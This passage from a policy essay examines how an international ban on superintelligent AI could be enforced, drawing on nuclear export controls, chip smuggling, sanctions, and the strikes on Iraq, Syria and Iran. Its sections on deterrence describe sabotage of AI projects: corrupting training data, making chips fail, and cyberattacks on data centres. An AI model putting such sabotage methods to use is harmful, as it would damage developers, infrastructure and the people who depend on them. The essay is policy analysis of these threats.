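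Whether Article IX would still work therefore depends on how good published models are at AI research when the ban begins. If they are poor at it, anyone breaking the ban still needs human experts, whom inspectors can watch for. But if the models are good enough, anyone with sixteen H100s could use them to look for better algorithms in private, and the parties would have to lower the chip limit or start monitoring much smaller computers.

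## Export controls, sanctions and military strikes

A government that runs a secret weapons programme will not prosecute its own officials for it, so other governments have to pressure it. They usually begin by refusing to sell it what the programme needs, and may then ask the UN Security Council for sanctions. In a few cases they have bombed its facilities.

### Denying supplies to nuclear programmes

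India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines, first published in 1978, list items made specifically for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuges. Members agree to export these to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the IAEA can inspect how the buyer uses them. In 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its secret programme as ordinary industrial goods, the group added a list of dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each member applies them through its own export laws.

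While working for a Dutch contractor in the early 1970s, A. Q. Khan learned which European companies made centrifuge parts. He first used that knowledge to buy parts for Pakistan. His agents ordered components and half-finished metalwork that the export lists did not yet cover, and falsely described the buyer. From 1987 he and his partners also sold centrifuge technology, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya.

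Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges from the A.Q. Khan network, which divided the work among workshops in several countries so that few of them handled anything close to a complete machine. A Malaysian factory made precision parts, Turkish workshops supplied electrical equipment, and traders in Dubai forwarded the goods under false paperwork. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Turkey did, but its workshops supplied the network anyway. American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship to divert to an Italian port, where searchers found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Two months later, Libya gave up its programme.

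By then the network had been selling for about 16 years, so the controls had failed to stop it, but they probably slowed its customers. Libya never had a working enrichment plant. Iran started its centrifuge programme in 1985 and first enriched uranium to reactor grade in 2006, although technical mistakes and political decisions also caused some of that delay.

### The chip supply chain and smuggling

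A competent workshop can make centrifuge parts, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment to produce them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC uses those machines in Taiwan to make most advanced AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory these chips need. A handful of governments could therefore cut off most of the world's supply.

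The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Washington has not applied the rules consistently. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences for NVIDIA's H200, a more capable successor to the H100, subject to conditions including a cap on volume. Chinese companies have struggled to fill the gap. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

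Smuggling has filled more of it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites evidence from indictments and news investigations pointing to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, its median estimate is higher, at 660,000, or about a third of China's total, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described an earlier search of Chinese online marketplaces that implied about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though the researchers considered the sellers' figures unreliable.

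Trade records give some independent support for the claim that chips are smuggled to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, but the gap does not prove smuggling, because countries sometimes record goods in transit differently.

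NVIDIA, which has an obvious interest in playing down the smuggling, calls it "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That may be true of NVIDIA's sales, but a small share of those sales can still be a large share of the chips China has.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA servers and rented them to customers including Alibaba. American officials have been investigating whether it also smuggled chips. CBS News' *2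 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) traced two of NVIDIA's customers in California to Chinese owners. Remote access is not a problem for uranium controls, because a country must physically have enriched uranium to use it.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 13,000 H100s, so Epoch AI's median estimate implies enough smuggled chips for about 50 clusters of that size. An AI ban would fail if smugglers supplied one such cluster to a government determined to build ASI. However, the smuggling has flourished partly because the Chinese government has no reason to stop it. Under the MIRI draft agreement, China would be a leading enforcer, and smugglers would have to find a buyer elsewhere.

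Governments could also make stolen chips less useful, which they cannot do with uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that the United States track AI chips as carefully as enriched uranium. A chip could estimate its location from how long signals take to reach it from several known points, and shut down if it were in a forbidden country. It could also need a regularly renewed licence to keep running. Software updates could add such features to chips that already have the necessary security hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues present these features as a supplement to inspections and customs enforcement, since skilled attackers could defeat some of them.

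### Export controls on AI models

Export controls can cover software as well as hardware. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The next administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

The department went further on 12 June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order of the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

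The episode shows that a government can take a commercial model off the market quickly, without a new law, when the developer is within its jurisdiction and runs the model on servers it controls. The same order would have achieved much less against a model with published weights, because users would have kept their copies. It would also have had little effect on a Chinese developer using chips in China. The episode is therefore a better precedent for enforcing an AI ban within a country than for enforcing one between countries.

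### Security Council referrals and sanctions

When a state breaks its inspection agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Iraq faced the harshest sanctions. The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with it in August 1990, after it invaded Kuwait, and kept much of the embargo in place until 2003 to make it disarm. Iraq lost its nuclear programme after its army was defeated and inspectors entered the country, and never rebuilt it. But the embargo impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and researchers cannot separate its effect on the nuclear programme from the effects of the inspections and the war.

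The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council demanded that it stop enriching uranium. Iran refused, and the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions. Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013. American and European restrictions on its oil and banks went well beyond the Council's resolutions. They roughly halved Iran's oil exports from 2012 and helped bring about the 2015 deal, which limited the programme about nine years after the Council's first demand.

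The UN sanctions returned in 2025, after the United States and Iran failed to agree on how to restore the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In June 2026 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and on 9 September it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new measures, so the Arms Control Association expects the Council to do nothing.

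North Korea is the clearest case of sanctions failing. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the country's first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them repeatedly, yet North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. Trade with China kept its economy going. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored violations.

Vetoes would be a bigger problem for an AI ban, because the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, both permanent members of the Security Council. The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to avoid the Council's delays. A party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the agreement's own executive council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Even this timetable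 may be too slow, since 10,000 H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 28 hours, before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint.

Economic sanctions are even slower, and Iran's case suggests that a state can make great progress before they start to hurt. They are more useful as a threat against a government that has not yet decided to build a cluster or that needs foreign replacements for its ageing chips.

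### Strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, particularly with French technicians and IAEA inspectors on site.

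The best study of what followed is *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, also a political scientist, who used Iraqi sources. She found that the attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon, and IAEA inspectors had missed the secret work throughout.

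Syria's case gives more support to the use of force. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor in the eastern desert, which Syria had built in secret with North Korean help. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. It let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and then refused further access. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor and reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Nobody has found evidence that Syria rebuilt the programme. The programme had depended heavily on foreign help, and civil war broke out in 2011. Islamic State later controlled much of the surrounding province, so the strike may have kept a reactor out of its hands.

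Iran's programme was much larger than either of these, with thousands of trained people and several sites. Before June 2025, American military intelligence estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by only a few months, but the Pentagon soon raised its estimate to as much as two years.

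The attack may have destroyed the plants but not the uranium. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched stock, 440.9 kg, dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The stock was enriched up to 60 per cent, so it contained about ten significant quantities of uranium-235. The agency cannot now establish how much remains or where it is.

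Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that, 17 months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

| Strike | What it destroyed | What happened to the programme | What inspectors could see afterwards |
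|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor, not yet operating | Iraq began a secret weapons programme | Declared sites, but not the secret work |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor, nearly finished | No known revival | The cleared site, once |
| Iran, June 2025 | Three enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged | Official estimates of delay ranged from months to two years | Undamaged sites only, as of November 2026 |

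### Iran in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and again hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The stated aim of the war was to keep Iran from building a bomb. After three months, the IAEA had made no major change to its assessment of the programme, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026), though without access the agency would have found it hard to detect a change.

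On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). Iran reaffirmed that it would never acquire nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and the United States promised to end sanctions as part of a final deal. Fighting resumed about two weeks later.

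By December the talks had stalled. President Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, and the IAEA reported regular traffic at the tunnels where Iran is thought to keep its uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Murphy reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran says the bombed sites are too damaged to access safely, while Western governments cite the IAEA's view that no technical obstacle remains.

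Newsroom America's *FDD Brief* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from November that Western officials saw a growing chance of more strikes. But the Arms Control Association thought an escalation unlikely because Trump would probably face resistance from both Republicans and Democrats.

The strikes have so far left Iran with fewer centrifuges and the IAEA with much less information. Whether that was a good trade-off depends on what Iran has done with its uranium, which no outsider can verify.

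### The legal dispute over preventive strikes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no penalties, and it gives a state no right to use force against another that it finds in breach.

The UN Charter prohibits force between states, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also strike first to stop an imminent attack. Fewer accept a strike on a facility that might produce a weapon years later, because the same reasoning would let almost any government attack a rival whose power was growing.

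Israel claimed self-defence for its 1981 attack, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council said nothing about the 2007 attack. In 2025 the United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Supporters argued that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict and that waiting until Iran had a bomb would have been too late. Most scholars who commented publicly were not persuaded, and the Arms Control Association calls both the 2025 and 2026 attacks illegal.

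### Article XII of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft agreement would authorise preventive force. Article XII is based on the claim that ASI development anywhere would threaten every party. It allows a party to take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that any state or group is trying to build ASI in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. These actions can target non-parties, including states that have withdrawn from the agreement.

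The permitted actions include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware or the facilities that support it. The article also sets limits:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and force is a last resort. Except in emergencies, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council come first.
- The attacker must publish a statement that identifies its target and the conditions under which it will stop.
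- It may not use the action to change a government, extract resources or annex territory.
- The executive council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a party that misused the article.

Other parties agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unstated. They made theirs explicit because they think a clear warning deters better, and because written conditions make abuse easier to identify.

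Article XII invokes the Charter's right of self-defence, but it cannot settle the dispute over what that right allows. A treaty does not remove the rights of states outside it, and the Charter prevails over any conflicting agreement. A non-member could therefore still call an attack on its data centre aggression. Parties could more plausibly agree in advance to seizures or inspections on their own territory.

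Strikes also tend to destroy the evidence that the article depends on. A Protective Action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when inspectors verify that the chips are gone, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. The first two conditions require access. Iran denied inspectors access after June 2025, and a government whose data centre had just been bombed might do the same. The attacker would then decide for itself when to stop.

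Scher and colleagues list the June 2025 strikes and a four-day American and British bombing campaign against Iraq in December 1998 as precedents. Inspectors left Iraq just before that campaign and did not return for almost four years. They also cite Stuxnet, computer code reportedly written by the United States and Israel, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced the machines and carried on. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also presents the strike on Iran as part of a method that "has worked before". The precedents show that states will use limited force against a programme they fear, but they are weaker evidence that one round of force ends it.

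### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, want states to deter one another without a general ban. They argue that any government would fear for its survival if a rival came close to superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. Governments would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have little reason to begin.

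Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. They consider MAIM the default already, because AI projects are easy to damage. They describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying on a developer's staff and messages. It then moves to covert measures, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, and then to open cyberattacks on data centres and power stations. The last two steps are missile strikes on those sites and, finally, threats against unrelated targets.

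They doubt that a government could protect itself by burying its data centres. Construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. Hackers and disloyal employees would remain a danger after it opened.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to maintain the stand-off by telling each other which actions would provoke which responses, putting large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that rivals do not attack ordinary commercial services. They see the stand-off as a temporary way to gain time for safer development.

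This plan differs from the MIRI draft mainly in what it forbids. Governments could keep improving AI as long as no rival saw them trying to gain a decisive lead, whereas the MIRI draft sets a fixed limit for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want dangerous capabilities and would suspect each other of cheating. They argue that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would collapse. The MIRI draft includes both, so this criticism applies to it less than to a simple pause.

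### Objections to force against AI projects

A government cannot deter a project it does not notice. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but the evidence on cooling equipment showed that this is reliable only for large ones. Even at a known site, satellites cannot reveal whether a developer is close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spies for that, and argue that an unknown flaw in a phone or messaging program would be enough to get into most companies. This may be true of today's companies, but a state that expected sabotage would isolate its networks, vet its staff and split its chips among smaller sites. Iraq reacted to Osirak in a similar way, by pursuing nuclear weapons in secret.

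The MIRI draft has an advantage here because its parties would look for excess computation and undeclared chips, not signs of superintelligence. But given the draft's presumption about unauthorised runs, the parties might bomb a site that was training something harmless.

AI could also advance faster than governments can decide to act. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing their own research might compress ten years of development into one. At that speed, the three months between the IAEA board's finding against Iran in June 2026 and its referral in September would correspond to two and a half years of AI progress. They could answer that covert sabotage needs no vote and that governments can prepare it in advance. But preparing it means breaking into a rival's systems in peacetime, and the rival may discover the intrusion and think an attack has begun.

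A strike on a data centre achieves less if the developer has stored copies of the model's weights elsewhere during training, because it then destroys the chips but only the training done since the last copy. The missing Iranian uranium is a milder version of the same problem, since uranium cannot be copied. Supporters of force can fairly reply that weights are useless without hardware, and that replacing thousands of advanced chips would take a long time if suppliers refused to sell. A strike therefore works best when it is combined with strict export controls and carried out early, before training has produced anything worth copying, though the evidence of danger is also weakest at that stage.

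The most serious objection to military strikes is that they could lead to nuclear war. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked them. The United States considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but decided against it both times, partly because it feared a wider war. Attacking a major Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous than any of these actual or proposed strikes, because both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

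Hendrycks and colleagues answer that cyberattacks would usually be enough, and that an escalation ladder both sides understand would stop a limited attack from becoming a general war. The nuclear stand-off offers some support, since Washington and Moscow avoided direct war for decades. But each could recognise a nuclear attack and was sure the other would respond. It is much harder to know when an AI project has crossed a line that nobody has defined, and a government may gamble that its rivals will not risk a war over a training run.

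*If Anyone Builds It* argues instead that if the major powers all believed superintelligence would kill everyone, they would not want to build it, and even a sceptical leader elsewhere would hesitate to defy them together. On this view, force would rarely be necessary, and the United States and China would use it against third countries. The MIRI draft suits that case reasonably well, but works badly if one of the two accuses the other, because the executive council that reviewed the strike would at first consist of the attacker and its target.

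## Why states accept a ban and why they leave

Other states can sanction or bomb a weak country that breaks a ban, but no state could do that to the United States or China without unacceptable risk. A ban on ASI would therefore last only while both governments preferred it to the alternatives. The NPT was never tested in this way, because it required its most powerful members to give up very little.

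### What the NPT offers its members

Most NPT members agree not to have nuclear weapons and in return get a right to civilian nuclear technology under Article IV. The article also commits members that have this technology to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarmament.

Article VI has no deadline. When the Cold War ended, more than 20 years after the treaty opened for signature, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other, according to an essay by the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud in the magazine Asterisk. The United States and Russia have since cut their stocks by about four-fifths but have set no date for eliminating the rest. Many other countries lost patience and in 2017 negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed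 state has joined.

Members also gain some assurance about their neighbours. Argentina and Brazil each had an enrichment programme that worried the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect both programmes, and they joined the NPT later that decade. Neither had much reason to want a bomb once it could check that the other wasn't building one.

Under Article X, a member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must describe these events to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it needs nobody's agreement. A lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) interprets the clause as a way for a threatened state to leave and build weapons. The clause made joining less risky, but it also gave a lawful way out to a state that had used its membership to learn the technology.

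### Why only nine states have the bomb

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A month earlier his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told him in a secret study that eight more countries might acquire the bomb by 1973: Australia, China, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa, Sweden and West Germany. Only China and Israel had it by then. India tested a device in 1974, South Africa built its first bomb a few years later, and the other four never built one.

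Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make the bomb had yet resisted the temptation. Today nine states have nuclear weapons: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. About two dozen countries have enough nuclear technology to keep the option open but have gone no further. Robichaud thinks early forecasts of the bomb's spread were wrong partly because the forecasters saw the obstacles as technical.

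The treaty probably explains part of this restraint, but its effect is hard to measure because the states that least wanted the bomb were also the most willing to sign. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this and still found that joining made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

American protection mattered more in several of the hardest cases. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, so they had less need for their own bombs, and it could threaten to withdraw that protection. South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing about a third of its troops there, and abandoned it under American pressure. Taiwan closed its programme in 1988 after a senior scientist defected to the United States. The Soviet Union restrained its own allies in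 a similar way. Some NATO members also host American bombs, though lawyers still dispute whether the NPT permits this (Hood, 2026, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*).

The threat of sanctions worked better than the cases of Iran and North Korea suggest. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that sanctions look ineffective because the states most afraid of them never start a programme.

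Cost rarely stopped a government that was determined to build a bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who began Pakistan's programme, said his people would eat grass if they had to, and North Korea built its bombs after a famine. But most governments were never that determined, because a bomb would have made them a target, offended their allies and brought them no benefit. Robichaud suspects that the shared belief that respectable countries don't acquire nuclear weapons may have done more to limit their spread than treaties and threats.

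An AI ban would lack much of this support. Advanced AI is profitable and useful well before it becomes dangerous, so even governments that never wanted nuclear weapons want it. American pressure might restrain Britain or Japan, but neither the United States nor China depends on a protector that could threaten to abandon it.

### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered the end of the programme. Technicians took the bombs apart, South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors then checked the production records to make sure no weapon or material was missing.

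By 1989 South Africa had lost its main reason for having the bomb. Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and the Soviet threat was fading. President de Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation. Critics suspect that his white minority government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a black successor. The bombs had become a burden, and joining the NPT gave South Africa a way to prove that they were gone.

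North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 in return for a Soviet offer of nuclear power stations, which it never received. In March 1993, after the IAEA had caught it hiding plutonium, it gave notice that it would leave. It suspended the notice one day before it took effect, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, since it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The Security Council took no action, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

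North Korea saw the bomb as protection against an American attack, and Libya's experience has strengthened that view. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. North Korean officials have cited his fate ever since as a reason to keep their own weapons.

Some Iranian politicians now draw the same lesson. In September 2026 a member of parliament proposed leaving the NPT, arguing that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). A colleague on the national security committee replied that senior officials had ruled this out. In his view, Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing an exit earlier would bring harm without protection. Parliament was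 still discussing the idea in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, presented another senior member's case for leaving.

The committee member's reasoning shows why an exit clause is more dangerous in an AI ban than in the NPT. A state that leaves the NPT without a bomb is vulnerable while it builds one, which can take years, whereas a state that left an AI agreement with 100,000 working H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 12 days. The MIRI draft's threat of force against former members might keep a small country in the agreement, but it would do little to deter a nuclear-armed one from leaving.

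### Restraining the leading powers and their companies

The NPT's strongest enforcers, the United States and the Soviet Union, benefited from it because they kept their own arsenals and faced one fewer rival each time another country gave up the bomb. Under an AI ban, the United States and China would have to stop their own leading projects before they could credibly stop anyone else's, and each would have to police the other.

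The nearest nuclear precedent for this is a plan that failed. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, and that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and was already developing its own. Andrei Gromyko, who argued the Soviet case at the UN, later said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, because Stalin knew President Truman would keep his.

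An AI agreement would be easier to reach than a nuclear one in one respect. Nobody has built ASI, so the United States and China could stop together without either keeping an ASI in reserve. They would still start from unequal positions, because the United States has far more advanced chips.

Nuclear negotiators faced hardly any opposition from private companies, but a ban on advanced AI would. Bomb makers sold only to governments that the NPT allowed to keep nuclear weapons, and Article IV brought customers to firms that built power stations. NVIDIA, by contrast, took in $130 billion in the year to January 2025, mostly from chips for data centres, and its sales have grown since. Under the MIRI draft, companies could go on selling access to existing models, but investors have put in money expecting much better ones. A government that agreed to a ban would have to explain the fall in share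 prices to voters whose pensions depend on them.

Industry sometimes supports a ban on its own products. The chemical company DuPont backed international limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. AI companies could sell specialised medical or scientific systems instead of ASI, though probably for much less. Some of their leaders also have reason to accept shared limits, since none of them wants to slow down alone. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development. But slower development would still lead to ASI, which the MIRI draft would forbid.

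### Universal bans on chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention are better models in form for an AI ban than the NPT, because they have the same rules for every member, as an AI ban would. No member has left either convention. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and had destroyed all of it by 2017. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes and had destroyed all of it by 2023.

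The great powers had less to lose from bans on biological and chemical weapons, though. When President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, his advisers considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also feared that poorer states could copy them cheaply. Chemical weapons had lost much of their value against troops with masks and protective suits. The Soviet Union, which did value germ weapons, signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built Biopreparat, a secret germ weapons programme.

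American chemical manufacturers lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention. They did not sell nerve gas, and the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so they would have lost exports if the United States had not joined. An AI agreement could use similar trade rules to draw in countries that need chips. But several leading AI companies are trying to build artificial superintelligence, the product the agreement would ban, so they have a reason to oppose it that the chemical manufacturers did not have.

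Universal membership doesn't guarantee compliance. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later blamed its air force for further chemical attacks.

### What an AI agreement could offer

The MIRI draft comes closest to the NPT in what it offers smaller countries. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries that still refused to join could face sanctions. On the draft's initial two-member council, neither the United States nor China could outvote the other, so each would in effect have a veto. That is probably the least that either would accept, but each could also use its veto to block a finding against itself.

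A country that receives shared chips could misuse them, just as India used a reactor supplied by Canada to make plutonium for the bomb it tested in 1974. The MIRI draft reduces this danger by keeping large clusters under inspection, but a member that expelled the inspectors would still have the chips.

The MIRI draft says less about what China would gain from stopping. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) in September 2026, starts from that question. It proposes that the United States stop restricting China's chip supply if China agrees to a jointly controlled pace of AI development. Both countries would ban recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI), and China would get access to the world's chips on equal terms.

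The institute argues that without a deal, China has fewer chips but can put all its effort into better algorithms, and a breakthrough might let it catch up. If China agreed to stop using AI to improve algorithms while the chip controls stayed in place, it would give up its best chance of catching up and remain in second place, so it would do better to refuse. If it came to expect permanent American military superiority, it might even attack the chip factories in Taiwan. LawAI would keep the controls until there was a deal, then give them up as part of it.

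| Agreement | What members give up | What they get | Who has a special position |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Nuclear weapons | Civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament | Five states that keep their weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | Trade in restricted chemicals | Nobody |
| MIRI draft agreement | Large training runs and related research | Security and monitored access to AI | The United States and China, on the council |
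| LawAI proposal | Use of AI to build better AI | For China, chips on equal terms; for the United States, Chinese restraint | Only the two countries take part |

This reasoning is sound if China sees AI purely as a contest. If Chinese leaders also feared losing control of a self-improving system, a ban could leave them better off even with the chip controls in place, because it would lower their risk of disaster. Equal access would still make agreement easier but would no longer be essential.

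Access to chips may also be a weaker incentive for China than LawAI hopes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to widespread smuggling and to better algorithms, both of which reduce what China would gain if the controls ended. Equal access would also leave China with a much larger stock of chips if the deal broke down. American negotiators could limit that danger by releasing chips in stages, each after a period of verified compliance.

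LawAI cites the Cold War as a precedent because Washington and Moscow agreed to keep roughly equal numbers of warheads. Chinese officials may draw a different lesson. When an American columnist mentioned the superpowers' nuclear agreements at a meeting in Beijing, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*). On the American side, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing has long wanted talks on AI safety but shows little willingness to make firm commitments or keep them.

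### How much depends on believing in the danger

When diplomats negotiated the NPT, people already knew what a nuclear weapon did to a city. Robichaud compares AI with nuclear physics in the 1930s, when a few scientists could see the potential for harm but anyone who described Hiroshima in advance would have seemed like a crank. But Hiroshima did not immediately lead states to show restraint. Within two weeks of the bombing, Stalin had set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet programme. A frightening demonstration of AI might likewise persuade some governments to stop developing it and others to develop it faster.

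Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne points out that AI scientists have no comparable calculation to reassure anyone. He concludes that no state has an interest in superintelligent AI, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban.

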